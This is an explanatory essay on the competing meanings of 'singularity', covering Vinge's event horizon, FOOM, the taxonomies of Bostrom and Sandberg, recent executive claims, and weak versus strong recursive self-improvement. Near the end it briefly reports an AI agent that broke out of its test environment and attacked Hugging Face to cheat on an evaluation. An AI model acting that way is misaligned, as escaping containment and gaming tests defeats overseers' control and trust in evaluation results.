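Vinge argues for unknowability mainly by comparison with animals. Yudkowsky gave the idea a proper argument in 2007, but he was describing a school of thought, not his own position. He named Vinge as its advocate and listed himself under another school, the intelligence explosion. In the MIRI post where he defined FOOM, he also divided the event-horizon idea into a core claim and a strong claim.

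The core claim is that a future in which technology improves on human intelligence will be far weirder than most science fiction, because humans have been the smartest minds on the planet for a hundred thousand years and human brains produced all of its technology. The strong claim is that predicting what a superhuman intelligence will do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Only someone who plays chess as well as Deep Blue could know where it would move. He concluded that the future is "absolutely unpredictable" once greater minds exist.

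If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as it does against Kasparov by making the moves you predicted. So if you are not that good at chess, you cannot always predict its moves.

This is right about whole games, though not about every move. A beginner can often see that Deep Blue is about to capture an undefended queen. But someone who guessed each move correctly nine times out of ten would have only about a 1.5% chance of getting forty in a row. The argument also assumes that you have to work out the moves in your own head. If you had a copy of the program, you could run it to get the moves, but then the computer would be doing the predicting.

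Yudkowsky had defended an even stronger version in the 1997 exchange with Naam. Naam suggested that known physics might limit how much a superintelligence could compute, or how fast it could spread across the galaxy. Yudkowsky rejected even those limits and proposed that a superintelligence might get around the speed of light. Predicting such a mind seemed to him, "intuitively, if not formally", as impossible as getting an abacus to simulate a modern processor. By 2007 he was describing an intelligence explosion that would eventually hit physical limits, which is a prediction about what lies past the horizon.

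### Actions, outcomes and experience

"Unknowable" could mean that people cannot know what a superintelligence will do next, how things will turn out overall, or what it is like to be such a mind. Any of these could be true without the others. A fisherman may know where the salmon will be in October without knowing what it is like to be one. A gambler may understand the other players perfectly well and still not know who will win.

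The Deep Blue argument is strong when applied to particular actions, but extending it to outcomes requires further argument, because a spectator who can't guess Deep Blue's next move may still confidently expect it to win. Most of what people want to know about the future concerns outcomes, such as whether humans survive and who is in charge.

Vinge himself made predictions about outcomes. In his 1993 essay, he considers human extinction possible and expects minds to communicate far faster than speech allows. He also expects plenty of work for minds of roughly human ability, some of which might only process signals. In 1998 he recalled once suggesting that any goal a human could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the Singularity. He conceded that the physicist Michael Nielsen had since given good examples of clear goals that were not attainable. The suggestion was wrong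 as stated, but it was a bold prediction about outcomes that didn't require knowing how anyone would achieve them.

Vinge's argument about experience was stronger. He expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem. He concluded that such an era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds linked only by narrow channels. In the *Wired* interview *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), he applied the same idea to people who enhance themselves. Someone who became a million or a billion times greater would resemble their old self about as much as an adult resembles a zygote. He compared a person's essence to indigo dye, which looks black in a thimble and still fairly blue in a bathtub, but must spread further as the mind grows.

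Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 1998 discussion, accepted that people might be to posthumans as insects are to people, but he looked at how insects manage (Finney and colleagues). A butterfly understands nothing about human beings, but it avoids large animals, which helps it when someone comes with a net. Roaches and lice have lived off people for a very long time. Finney concluded that the mental life of posthumans might be far beyond anything people can imagine, while some simple facts about their behaviour remained predictable.

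The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because butterflies evolved their caution over millions of years as a great many less cautious insects died, and people would have much less time to learn which simple rules about superintelligence were right.

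## How have the two definitions been set against each other?

Hanson organised the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea because people talking about the singularity rarely stayed on one claim long enough to examine it. He invited Good and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, but neither sent a comment. That is a pity, because Good could have said whether he thought Vinge was still talking about his own intelligence explosion.

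Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*, used his comment to ask what everyone was talking about. He found at least three things that people called "the singularity", and he noticed that the same author sometimes meant different ones on different occasions. He gave each a name:

- Verticality is a point in time at which technology develops extremely fast.
- Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
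- Unpredictability is a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

FOOM is roughly Verticality plus Superintelligence, and the event-horizon thesis is roughly Superintelligence plus Unpredictability. People probably mix them up because both include Superintelligence.

Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three claims, Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability, but he couldn't tell which of them belonged to the definition. If the first two turned out to be true and Unpredictability false, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one that Vinge had described wrongly. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people did not talk past one another.

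Bostrom was asking whether there could be a singularity without an unpredictable future. Similar questions have been answered both ways. Naturalists who worked out that whales were not fish kept the word "whale" and corrected the description, but chemists who worked out that burning things take up oxygen, and do not give off phlogiston, concluded that phlogiston did not exist. Bostrom himself doubted Unpredictability and regretted that some people had put it in the definition.

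In his replies, Vinge called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, so a singularity could happen slowly and still count. He was vaguer about Unpredictability. He agreed that a prediction horizon was part of what he had wanted to convey, but his own two-point summary requires only that progress become less understandable than before. By that summary, a singularity could still occur if people foresaw the outlines of the new world, as long as they could not follow the machines' work. If they could follow everything, Vinge would have been wrong about part of what he meant by the word.

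The physicist Michael Nielsen divided up Vinge's idea differently. He thought it required AI to dominate every area of life in which human superiority had mattered, and people to be unable to predict anything after that. It also required what he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, that new technology will achieve anything the laws of physics allow, so trying to predict is pointless. None of these requirements concerns speed, so Nielsen and Bostrom disagreed about whether speed was part of Vinge's concept.

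### Strange now or strange later

Two people who disagreed about almost everything else in the discussion agreed that strangeness and speed are separate. Hanson argued that Vinge's view differed from a widely acceptable one essentially in its timing. Most people would admit that minds and societies might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge expected this to happen within a few years.

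Yudkowsky made the same point from the other side, in a post reprinted by Finney and colleagues. He asked whether readers would accept that the world in a million or a billion years would seem to them to have gone through a singularity, "Just in terms of unknowability, not in terms of speed?" He thought anyone who said yes had accepted the strange part and was only insisting on a comfortable pace.

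Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed over whether an argument for one definition could substitute for an argument for the other. Yudkowsky thought Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to debate until someone supplied a specific model with assumptions others could challenge. Hanson wanted Vinge to supply it. Yudkowsky answered that Vinge was busy, and that "If I support his vision with a coherent analysis, that counts too." Hanson did not accept this, because Yudkowsky's assumptions seemed too unusual to represent what Vinge probably meant.

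Hanson had a good point. Yudkowsky analysed how an AI at the human level might rapidly improve itself. Even if his analysis was right in every detail, Vinge's claim about understanding would still need its own defence.

### Three schools with two claims each

In the 2007 post for MIRI in which he defined FOOM, Yudkowsky sorted the debate into three schools of thought. He gave each a core claim and a strong claim:

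| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past did | Technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when inventions will arrive |
| Event horizon | Minds better than human will make the future far weirder than most science fiction | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict what they will do |
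| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, in a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and the loop goes FOOM |

He thought the core claims all support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. He did not explain how the core claims support each other, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If technology is speeding up, smarter minds will arrive sooner. If those minds can improve themselves, they will get further ahead of people, and the further ahead they get, the stranger their world is likely to be. Each step makes the next more likely but does not guarantee it.

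His example of a contradiction is a forecast for 2099 based on Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Starting from 2007, that is 46 more doublings, or about 70 trillion times as many transistors. Anyone who predicts this and also expects smarter-than-human AI well before 2099 contradicts both of the other schools. On the strong event-horizon view, nobody can know what such minds will do with chips. On the strong intelligence-explosion view, they will improve technology much faster than people did, so the old trend is too slow.

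FOOM and the event horizon conflict in a similar way, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell out how. Suppose someone switches on a machine on Monday that is slightly more intelligent than any person. The strong event-horizon claim applies from that moment, so nobody can predict what happens on Tuesday.

But people who expect FOOM make several predictions about what happens after a machine surpasses human intelligence. They expect it to work on improving itself and to succeed, with each success leading to more, until it becomes a superintelligence before running into physical limits. These predictions depend on what a mind greater than human decides to do. The machine might prefer to do something else, or it might find an objection to improving itself that no person has thought of. If you take the event horizon strictly, you have no grounds for ruling out either possibility.

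The two predictions conflict, even though both events could happen together. A machine could go FOOM in a world where nobody had any way of seeing it coming. But nobody could have good reason to predict both the FOOM and an absolute horizon, because a good reason to expect the FOOM would be knowledge about the period beyond the horizon, which is supposed to be unknowable.

The easiest way to reconcile the two definitions is to weaken the event horizon one. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* makes unpredictability part of the definition, but argues that people can expect the changes to be profound without knowing which new ideas and intentions will produce them. That leaves room for FOOM, but it means accepting that people can know something about what happens after greater minds arrive. Another way is to treat FOOM as one of many possibilities behind the horizon rather than as a forecast.

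Readers have disagreed about where Vinge belongs in this scheme. Yudkowsky listed him only under the event horizon. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) puts him equally in the intelligence-explosion school. Danaylov's placement fits the 1993 essay better, since Vinge quoted Good and expected a runaway. Yudkowsky's fits the position Vinge defended in 1998, when he treated the runaway as a side effect.

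### Does a definition need an argument?

Yudkowsky also complained that most definitions of the singularity had no separate premises and conclusions. His example was an old FAQ by the Extropians, whose mailing list had hosted the 1998 debate. The FAQ defined the singularity as the time when technology would be developing at its fastest, just before it began to slow down. Yudkowsky asked what made this an interesting point in history, apart from the definition, and what followed from it. He wanted "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition".

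Both main ideas pass this test. The feedback argument for FOOM and the Deep Blue argument for the event horizon might both fail, but each has a premise that critics can dispute.

Many of the definitions that Danaylov collected do not pass. One of them, from Kevin Kelly, the co-founder of *Wired*, is that the next five minutes will bring more change than the last million years. This gives a very high speed and no reason to expect it. (Danaylov's seventeenth definition is a blank for readers to fill in, which suggests that he did not think the matter was settled.)

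It is a bit odd to demand an argument from a definition, though reasonable to demand one from a school of thought. The definition of an earthquake doesn't need to include a reason for expecting one. Including the argument in the definition also brings back Bostrom's problem. If "singularity" means an explosion that happens for Good's reasons, and the explosion happens for other reasons, people will have to argue about whether it counts. It seems better to define the event and argue separately about whether it will happen.

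Muehlhauser and Salamon did something like this in their 2012 chapter on the intelligence explosion. "Singularity" was associated with several claims they did not want to defend, so they first explained what they were not claiming and cited Sandberg's catalogue of meanings as the reason.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

In 1998 Sandberg had distinguished only three kinds of singularity. One was a "Transcension" in which people become something more than human. Another was an inflexion point at which progress starts to slow, and the last was a wall beyond which the future is too weird to predict. By 2010 Sandberg had found nine in the literature:

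1. Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
2. Self-improving technology: better technology makes it quicker to develop the next technology.
3. Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop.
4. The emergence of superintelligence.
5. Prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict.
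6. Phase transition: the world shifts to a new form of organisation, for example when artificial minds succeed humanity.
7. Complexity disaster: a more connected world brings growing rewards but becomes less stable, until a crisis changes how it works.
8. Inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the point where it stops speeding up and starts slowing down.
9. Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time.

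Some definitions of the singularity are nearly opposites. An intelligence explosion is a reason to expect progress to speed up dramatically, while an inflexion point is the moment when progress begins to slow. Two people using different definitions could agree on everything that happens in the next century and still disagree about whether a singularity occurred.

Sandberg says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already identified his three main groups, one of which is "intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence". This group matches Bostrom's view only loosely, because Bostrom kept superintelligence separate from any claim about speed. Sandberg's own list also separates them. He describes a case in which machine ability rises by the same amount every year and continues past the human level. This produces superintelligence without an explosion, a possibility that is easy to overlook when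 both are placed in the same group.

His definition of the prediction horizon also allows for two causes, rapid change and superhuman intelligence. If rapid change is the cause, the horizon does depend on speed, and people might become unable to predict the future even if no machine ever became smarter than they are. Vinge's argument relies on superhuman intelligence instead, as does the definition in *Event Horizon Thesis*, a wiki entry by steven0461 (2012).

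### Infinity and the horizon

*Singularity: Nothing Unusual Except For Global Suicide*, an essay on the website Science 2.0, contrasts an "infinite singularity" with a "horizon singularity". In an infinite singularity, something well defined and observable, such as computing speed, becomes infinite. A horizon singularity is a point of no return after which events are somehow fundamentally less predictable than the future usually is. The essay compares the confusion between the two to an older confusion in physics between a black hole's singularity and its horizon.

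The essay rejects both. It dismisses infinite singularities as bad science because nobody could ever verify that a quantity had become infinite, even though nobody can disprove the idea. Against the horizon, it argues that AI will evolve together with its environment, as everything else does, and so should bring no new kind of unpredictability. For example, robots already build robots better than people can, and they developed along with the factories and businesses around them.

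The objection to infinity is sound but has little bearing on FOOM, which doesn't require infinite growth. An AI that became a million times more capable in a week would have gone FOOM. When Peter McCluskey, another participant in 1998, suggested replacing the word "singularity" with "the transcendence", Vinge agreed that the old word's greatest weakness was probably the false implication that something becomes infinite.

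Kurzweil comes closer to defending the infinite version. In the *Singularity is Near Epilogue*, he speculates that a future civilization might create and colonize other universes, so that its intelligence could eventually exceed any finite level. He compares this with singularities in mathematics. But growth can exceed any finite level without a singularity, as a rising straight line does.

The objection to the horizon is more relevant, but it is weaker than it looks. Species have always evolved along with their environments, yet humans still brought changes that no other animal could have foreseen. Co-evolution may explain why the world doesn't collapse when something new appears, but it doesn't mean the older inhabitants will understand what is happening.

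### A process, an event or an outcome

Sandberg noticed that confusion also arises because people disagree about whether the important thing is a point in time, the process around it or a long historical trend. The same disagreement came up in a later Twitter exchange between Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, and Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares of MIRI.

When Ladish asked about the vocabulary, Bensinger proposed a series of terms, each narrower than the last. "Rapid capability gain" meant that AI went quickly from having little impact to having an astronomically large one. A "hard takeoff" was a rapid gain that was also discontinuous, and an "intelligence explosion" was a hard takeoff caused by recursive self-improvement. He treated FOOM as another name for an intelligence explosion. His definitions therefore excluded the slow explosions that other writers discuss.

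Ladish liked the distinctions but missed the word "singularity". "Intelligence explosion" sounded to him like a process, and he wanted a word for the outcome. Soares replied that he thought of the singularity more as an event. He traced the word to Vinge's remark that the dawn of superintelligence obscures people's view of the future, and called the period afterward "post-singularity".

The word "singularity" is used for a process, an event and an outcome, which people normally tell apart by using different words. In a war, for example, the fighting is the process, the surrender is the event, and the new border is the outcome. FOOM is a process, so it makes sense to ask how long it takes and whether it might stall. The event-horizon thesis is mainly about the period after an event, so the natural questions are who can foresee that period and in how much detail. If one person says the singularity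 will be fast and another replies that it will be incomprehensible, the first may be talking about the process and the second about the outcome, and both may be right.

More recent definitions can differ from both ideas. Thorstad (2024) describes the singularity as a fundamental discontinuity in human history, after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. This defines the singularity by its outcome, which could be quite easy to foresee.

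### Four combinations

FOOM might happen or not, and people might or might not be able to foresee what comes after machines surpass them. That makes four combinations, and someone has defended each of them:

| | People cannot foresee what follows | People can foresee it in outline |
|---|---|---|
| Machines go FOOM | Vinge in 1993: a runaway, after which the old models no longer apply | Yudkowsky in 2007: a runaway that ends in superintelligence and stops at physical limits |
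| Machines do not go FOOM | Chislenko in 1998: no single break, but a horizon that people cross at different times | Hanson in 1998: new kinds of minds in a growing economy, with the usual fog ahead |

In his 1993 essay, Vinge expects the change to come perhaps "in the blink of an eye" and also to be "a greater unknown" than people are prepared for. The two expectations are consistent as long as people can predict some of what lies beyond the horizon. Suppose a machine redesigns itself a thousand times in a month, and by the end humans can't understand its reasons for doing anything. People could have predicted the redesigns and still have no idea what the machine will do the following month.

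Yudkowsky at first held a similar position. In his 1998 comment, he expected the final stage to take perhaps a fraction of a second. Asked what life would be like afterward, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. But in *Singularity Analysis*, another early piece, he predicts a sharp surge in an AI's intelligence once it can program itself, and says he isn't arguing for "unknowability".

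Spectators can expect Deep Blue to win without guessing its moves, and a FOOM could be foreseeable in the same way. People would need to know what the AI was trying to do and have a rough idea of what was physically possible. The futurist John Smart, one of the writers on Danaylov's list, held a similar view. He thought self-improvement might become effectively instantaneous from a human point of view, but he disagreed with those who said that later events must be incomprehensible. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes advice on property claims in outer space and the rights of digital beings, which would be pointless if nobody could foresee anything. However, Forethought expects a century of progress in a decade, which is much slower than FOOM.

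Alexander Chislenko, an AI researcher, defended the opposite combination in 1998. He no longer believed in a single point after which development would speed up infinitely or break unpredictably. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on the observer and moves with the observer. He thought it had already arrived for most people, since they had no working model of their civilization, but that a large research organisation might see much further than any of its members. He expected periods of accelerating growth but distrusted simple extrapolation. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

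Chislenko's horizon does not require superhuman minds, so it is not exactly Vinge's. But Vinge's horizon could also occur without an explosion. Suppose machines pass the human level and then improve by a few percent a year for a century. By the end they are far beyond people, who may understand very little of what the machines do. Vinge expects unpredictability because the minds in charge are greater than human, and that would be true whether they took a week or a century to get there. Slower improvement would give people more chances to revise their forecasts. They might predict each year reasonably well from the year before, but the forecast they made for year 100 at the start could still be hopelessly wrong.

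Vinge also allowed for a gentle takeoff. In a September 1998 post in the selection by Finney and colleagues, he ranked the possibilities and put a very hard takeoff first. Further down was "Metaman", in which people and machines gradually merge into something like a single organism, probably with a very gentle takeoff. He recalled an audience member at a 1982 conference saying that this version had happened centuries ago.

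Hanson thought neither would happen. He accepted that the next century would probably bring new kinds of minds, including human minds copied into computers and sped up, and that the economy would grow in spurts as people found the easy ways to improve them. He thought all this might make the future somewhat harder to foresee, but not impossible. Such a world is easy to describe. Machines do the work of engineers and lawyers, each improvement is harder to find than the last, and people can understand what the machines are doing if someone explains it to them.

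Yudkowsky's combination shows that FOOM does not entail the horizon, and Chislenko's shows that the horizon does not entail FOOM, once the slow machines are smarter than people. Evidence for FOOM is still some evidence for a horizon, because a sudden explosion would leave people less time to study the new minds and would probably take those minds further beyond human ability before anyone could react.

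Hanson's own comment shows how separate the questions are, because he could have been right about speed and still wrong about understanding. He divided Vinge's case into two claims, that smarter entities produce still smarter ones faster, and that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. He disputed the first by arguing from economics and the history of education that improvements get harder to find. He disputed the second on the grounds that people can think in abstractions and goldfish can't.

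## When were these the main meanings of the word, and what do people mean by it now?

From about 2005 to 2014, FOOM and the event horizon were leading meanings of "singularity" among a fairly small group of futurists and early AI-safety writers. They seem to have cared much more about FOOM, the intelligence explosion, than about the event horizon. Outside that group, the best-known meaning was probably Kurzweil's accelerating change, because his 2005 book was a bestseller.

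### Who used which meaning

The group's main organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky and others founded in 2000. The institute held its Singularity Summits every year from 2006 to 2012, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky also put much of his time into the web forum LessWrong. The forum's wiki lists his three schools and names the intelligence explosion as the one the site broadly focuses on. A well-known 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers had "singularity" in its title but was mostly about an intelligence explosion.

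Everyone in the group knew the event horizon meaning, but few put it first. Yudkowsky's 2007 list named Vinge as the only advocate of this meaning, and by then Vinge had softened his position. In *Singularity Defined and Refined*, Singularity Utopia (2013) expected a colossal intelligence explosion and denied that unpredictability had anything to do with it.

The public mostly knew about Kurzweil. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, and he recalls in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that it went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. It was an easy mistake to make. Kurzweil had helped to launch the Summit and was on the Institute's board for several years. *The Singularity Wars*, an insider's history posted in February 2013, describes a conference where speakers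 talked about whatever technology interested them and only occasionally about an intelligence explosion. (A commenter who had looked through the board's minutes added that, for most of his time on the board, Kurzweil didn't know he was on it.)

Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found in 2008, used the word more loosely still. Transpolitica describes its meaning as roughly the disruption that follows when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film. Kurzweil, by contrast, was writing about the end of human life as we know it, in the 2040s. Graduates of the university's courses also began using the word as the school's name, as in "I was at Singularity last week".

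Some people within the group thought this had ruined the word. Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* reports that when Kurzweil announced the university, the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov complained that three competing schools had left "singularity" without any useful meaning. If the word only means dramatic technological change, it also covers existing products such as the iPhone. Singularity Utopia kept meeting people who thought the Singularity had already happened, and blamed the university for it.

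This evidence comes from people who cared enough about the word to argue over it, and none of them counted how often people used it in each sense. But they complained about the looser meanings for years, which is good evidence that those meanings were common.

### How the word went out of use

In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit from the Singularity Institute, which agreed to change its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its announcement of 30 January, MIRI (2013) explained that it wanted to avoid confusion between the two brands, and added that its staff and supporters had positive associations with the old name. So the renaming is only weak evidence that the Institute had rejected the idea of a singularity, or even the word. MIRI did mention that researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name.

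*The Singularity Wars* said more bluntly that it was time to "stop using the word." It also approved of the new name because it avoided "artificial intelligence", a phrase software companies had treated as taboo since the field's collapse in the early 1990s.

The following year Bostrom, who had tried to sort out the word's meanings in 1998, rejected it outright. On the first page of the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) says the book is not about the "miscellaneous notions" gathered under the name. A few pages later he explains that people had used the word in many different senses and that it had picked up an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura" of techno-utopianism. He kept one of the ideas, the intelligence explosion, under that name, but dropped unpredictability, which he had already doubted in 1998.

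Naam, who had preferred "event fog" to "event horizon" in 1997, objected for another reason. In Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity?*, he accepts that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle, but he dislikes the word "singularity" because in mathematics it refers to dividing by zero.

AISafety.info, which writes introductions to AI safety, now says that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that the AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems pursue what people want, no longer uses the word much. The word survived elsewhere. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the terms that 28 publications have used since 1965. "Singularity" is one of the few that caught on beyond the publication that coined them, partly because economists kept using it.

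### What replaced it

The terms that replaced it are not all new, but they separate ideas that "singularity" had combined. AISafety.info uses "intelligence explosion" in Good's sense and "hard takeoff" for any sudden transition to superintelligence, whatever the cause. It treats "FOOM" as roughly synonymous with "hard takeoff".

That makes FOOM broader than it was in 2007, when it meant a chain reaction of self-improvement. One reason is that Yudkowsky changed his mind about the likely cause. He now thinks ordinary improvements by human engineers may produce big enough leaps in ability before self-improvement does. Paul Christiano, another AI-safety researcher, thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects a slow takeoff. Both could be said to believe in the singularity, so the terms "hard" and "soft" takeoff express their disagreement about speed more clearly than "singularity"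 does.

Some of the newer definitions are numerical. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The economist William Nordhaus, whose definition is also in Cunningham's collection, still uses "Singularity", for the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so Christiano's slow takeoff would bring the world almost exactly to Nordhaus's Singularity, though the two terms suggest very different events.

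None of these terms refers to the event horizon. Specialists gave the intelligence explosion several new names but largely stopped naming the event horizon. AISafety.info mentions unknowability only as something that older versions of "singularity" stressed. In Cunningham's collection, Vinge's definition is the only one about old models ceasing to apply, and most of the later ones are about growth rates or how much research a machine can do.

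Journalists still use the old name for it. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (2026) defines the singularity as the point beyond which people cannot predict or control how technology develops. People also still combine the two ideas. The blogger Noah Smith, in his introduction to Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), describes a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM" that creates a technological Singularity, and credits the scenario to Vinge's novels.

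### Altman's gentle singularity

The word came back into the news in 2025. On 23 February Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." Klainerman quotes this alongside Altman's claim in June that we had already passed the event horizon and the takeoff had started.

The first sentence of Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* borrows from both ideas, but the rest of the essay describes something else. If he meant Vinge's horizon, he should have been unable to see what came next, yet he predicts that 2026 will likely bring systems that can work out novel insights, and that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He expects people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. Near the end he writes that most of the path ahead "is now lit, and the dark areas are receding fast", whereas an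 event horizon would hide the path. He finds it hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but nobody in 2015 could have listed the discoveries of 2025 either.

Altman doesn't describe FOOM either. He thinks the most significant use of AI may be to speed up AI research. He calls the help that existing tools give "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but says this is not the same as a system that updates its own code completely autonomously. He writes that progress would be "quite different" if AI let people do a decade's research in a year or a month, but he does not predict that it will.

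Altman's view is closest to Kurzweil's. He describes exponential progress along "one smooth curve", with people slowly merging with machines and each wonder becoming routine before the next arrives. He observes that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is true of any exponential. If some ability doubles every year, the coming year will always add more than the past ten years did. But because this holds everywhere on the curve, no point on it is special enough to be an event horizon that we could be past.

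Klainerman offers the kindest reading, that by "event horizon" Altman meant a point of no return. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, defines that as the time after which human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change the outcome. In November 2026 he thought it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity would pass this point during 2027. On his view, Altman was at least a year and a half early.

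A press article, *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025), gave another reading, taking Altman's "event horizon" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. On this reading, the event horizon is the start of an intelligence explosion, so one phrase now covers both ideas that Yudkowsky had separated. By Altman's own account, AI had passed that point only in a rudimentary form.

### Has it begun?

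In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, placed humanity only in the "foothills" of the singularity. In July the claims became simpler. Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July, and three days later Altman told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." That month an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, reasonably calls Altman's remark "a claim about a word".

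The claim is premature by Kurzweil's definition, since he expects the Singularity nearly twenty years from now. He thinks the acceleration leading up to it is already under way and began long before computers. Under Singularity University's definition, singularities have begun many times, and the one in photography has already ended.

If the word means FOOM, someone who says that an explosion has begun is mainly predicting that the gains will keep accelerating. As in Fermi's reactor, a process just below the threshold looks almost the same at first as one just above it, so an impressive month or break-in is weak evidence that the threshold has been crossed.

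For Vinge, the singularity begins when minds greater than human arrive, and that moment may be impossible to date. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, who object that humans and machines are not advancing along a single scale. AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others any child can do. Such a system could be superhuman at mathematics for years before anyone agreed that it was a greater mind.

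Sceptics use their own definitions. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The agent that attacked Hugging Face was pursuing a task people had given it, and OpenAI could still shut it down. Those are good reasons to doubt that AI has become independent, but independence is separate from both FOOM and the event horizon. For example, an obedient AI could design a far better successor every time someone asked it to, while a mediocre AI could escape and pay for its own computers without ever improving.

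The claim that the singularity did not happen is just as ambiguous. Vinge's window runs to 2030 and Kurzweil's date is 2045, so by their dates it is too early to say. People also point out that life feels normal. This is fair evidence against a FOOM, which would be hard to overlook for long, but poor evidence against a point of no return. Bostrom compares the situation to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the horizon without noticing.

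Normal life is no evidence against Altman's gentle singularity either, because he expects wonders to become routine. But if a strange year would also confirm it, we can't test his claim by how strange or ordinary life seems. Nordhaus's definition is much easier to test. The world economy is growing by a few percent a year, so by his standard the singularity has not begun, and anyone can check the figure again next year.

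The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the executives' claims because none of them had defined the term. A shared definition would help, but it wouldn't end every argument. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports on two South African experts who agreed about the test but disagreed about whether AI had passed it.

### Weak and strong recursion

By mid-2026 the fashionable term was recursive self-improvement, or RSI. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces its sudden popularity to a report by the AI company Anthropic about how much of the company's code its model, Claude, was writing. In June, *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, a Hindustan Times article about Anthropic, covered RSI, a "fast take-off" and "going foom".

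People soon used "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean different things, as they had with "singularity". Naam complains that people apply it even to AI that merely makes human researchers more productive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, separates a "maximalist" version, in which an AI can design its own successor unaided, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies get steadily faster at their work. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* instead separates "easy" RSI, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, from "hard" RSI, in which an AI rebuilds itself while keeping its memories and goals. Clark's maximalist version counts as easy RSI because the AI designs a successor rather than rebuilding itself.

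Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, proposed another pair of names in *Iron Makes Iron* in November 2026. Weak recursion means that a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, ironworkers used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more track. Strong recursion means that a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. Ball thinks this has never happened, even with people, because parents don't design better brains for their children.

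Ball was responding to a study by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The study had found that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Ball asked who was specifying those tasks. He suspected it was usually human researchers, following goals that human managers had set, and if so, this was weak recursion.

Ball cares about the label because of how people might respond to it. He thinks AI should never control the development of its successors without real human oversight, and he wants outside evaluators to work inside the largest companies. But he worries that people who hear that "RSI has begun" will want to ban using AI in AI research altogether, which he thinks the risks of weak recursion don't justify. This conclusion is convenient for someone at OpenAI, though he writes that the views are his own, and the distinction is sensible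 regardless.

However, the distinction between weak and strong recursion is about who does the work, and it doesn't settle how fast the work goes. Ball expects that weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than it ever has. Even if people still chose every experiment, each improvement might lead to more than one other. Strong recursion could still fizzle out if the gains kept shrinking.

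Mowshowitz sets a higher bar for saying that RSI has clearly begun. He accepts that it has no single starting moment, but he looks for a point where people are increasingly out of the loop and progress is accelerating, with every sign that the acceleration will continue. A laboratory where machines did all the research but improved by the same modest amount every year would have strong recursion in Ball's sense without meeting Mowshowitz's standard.

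## Does AI that can improve AI have to produce an explosion?

Even if machines did all the research in a laboratory, the research might not keep speeding up. Hanson argued in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea that designers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the task can get harder as the designer gets smarter.

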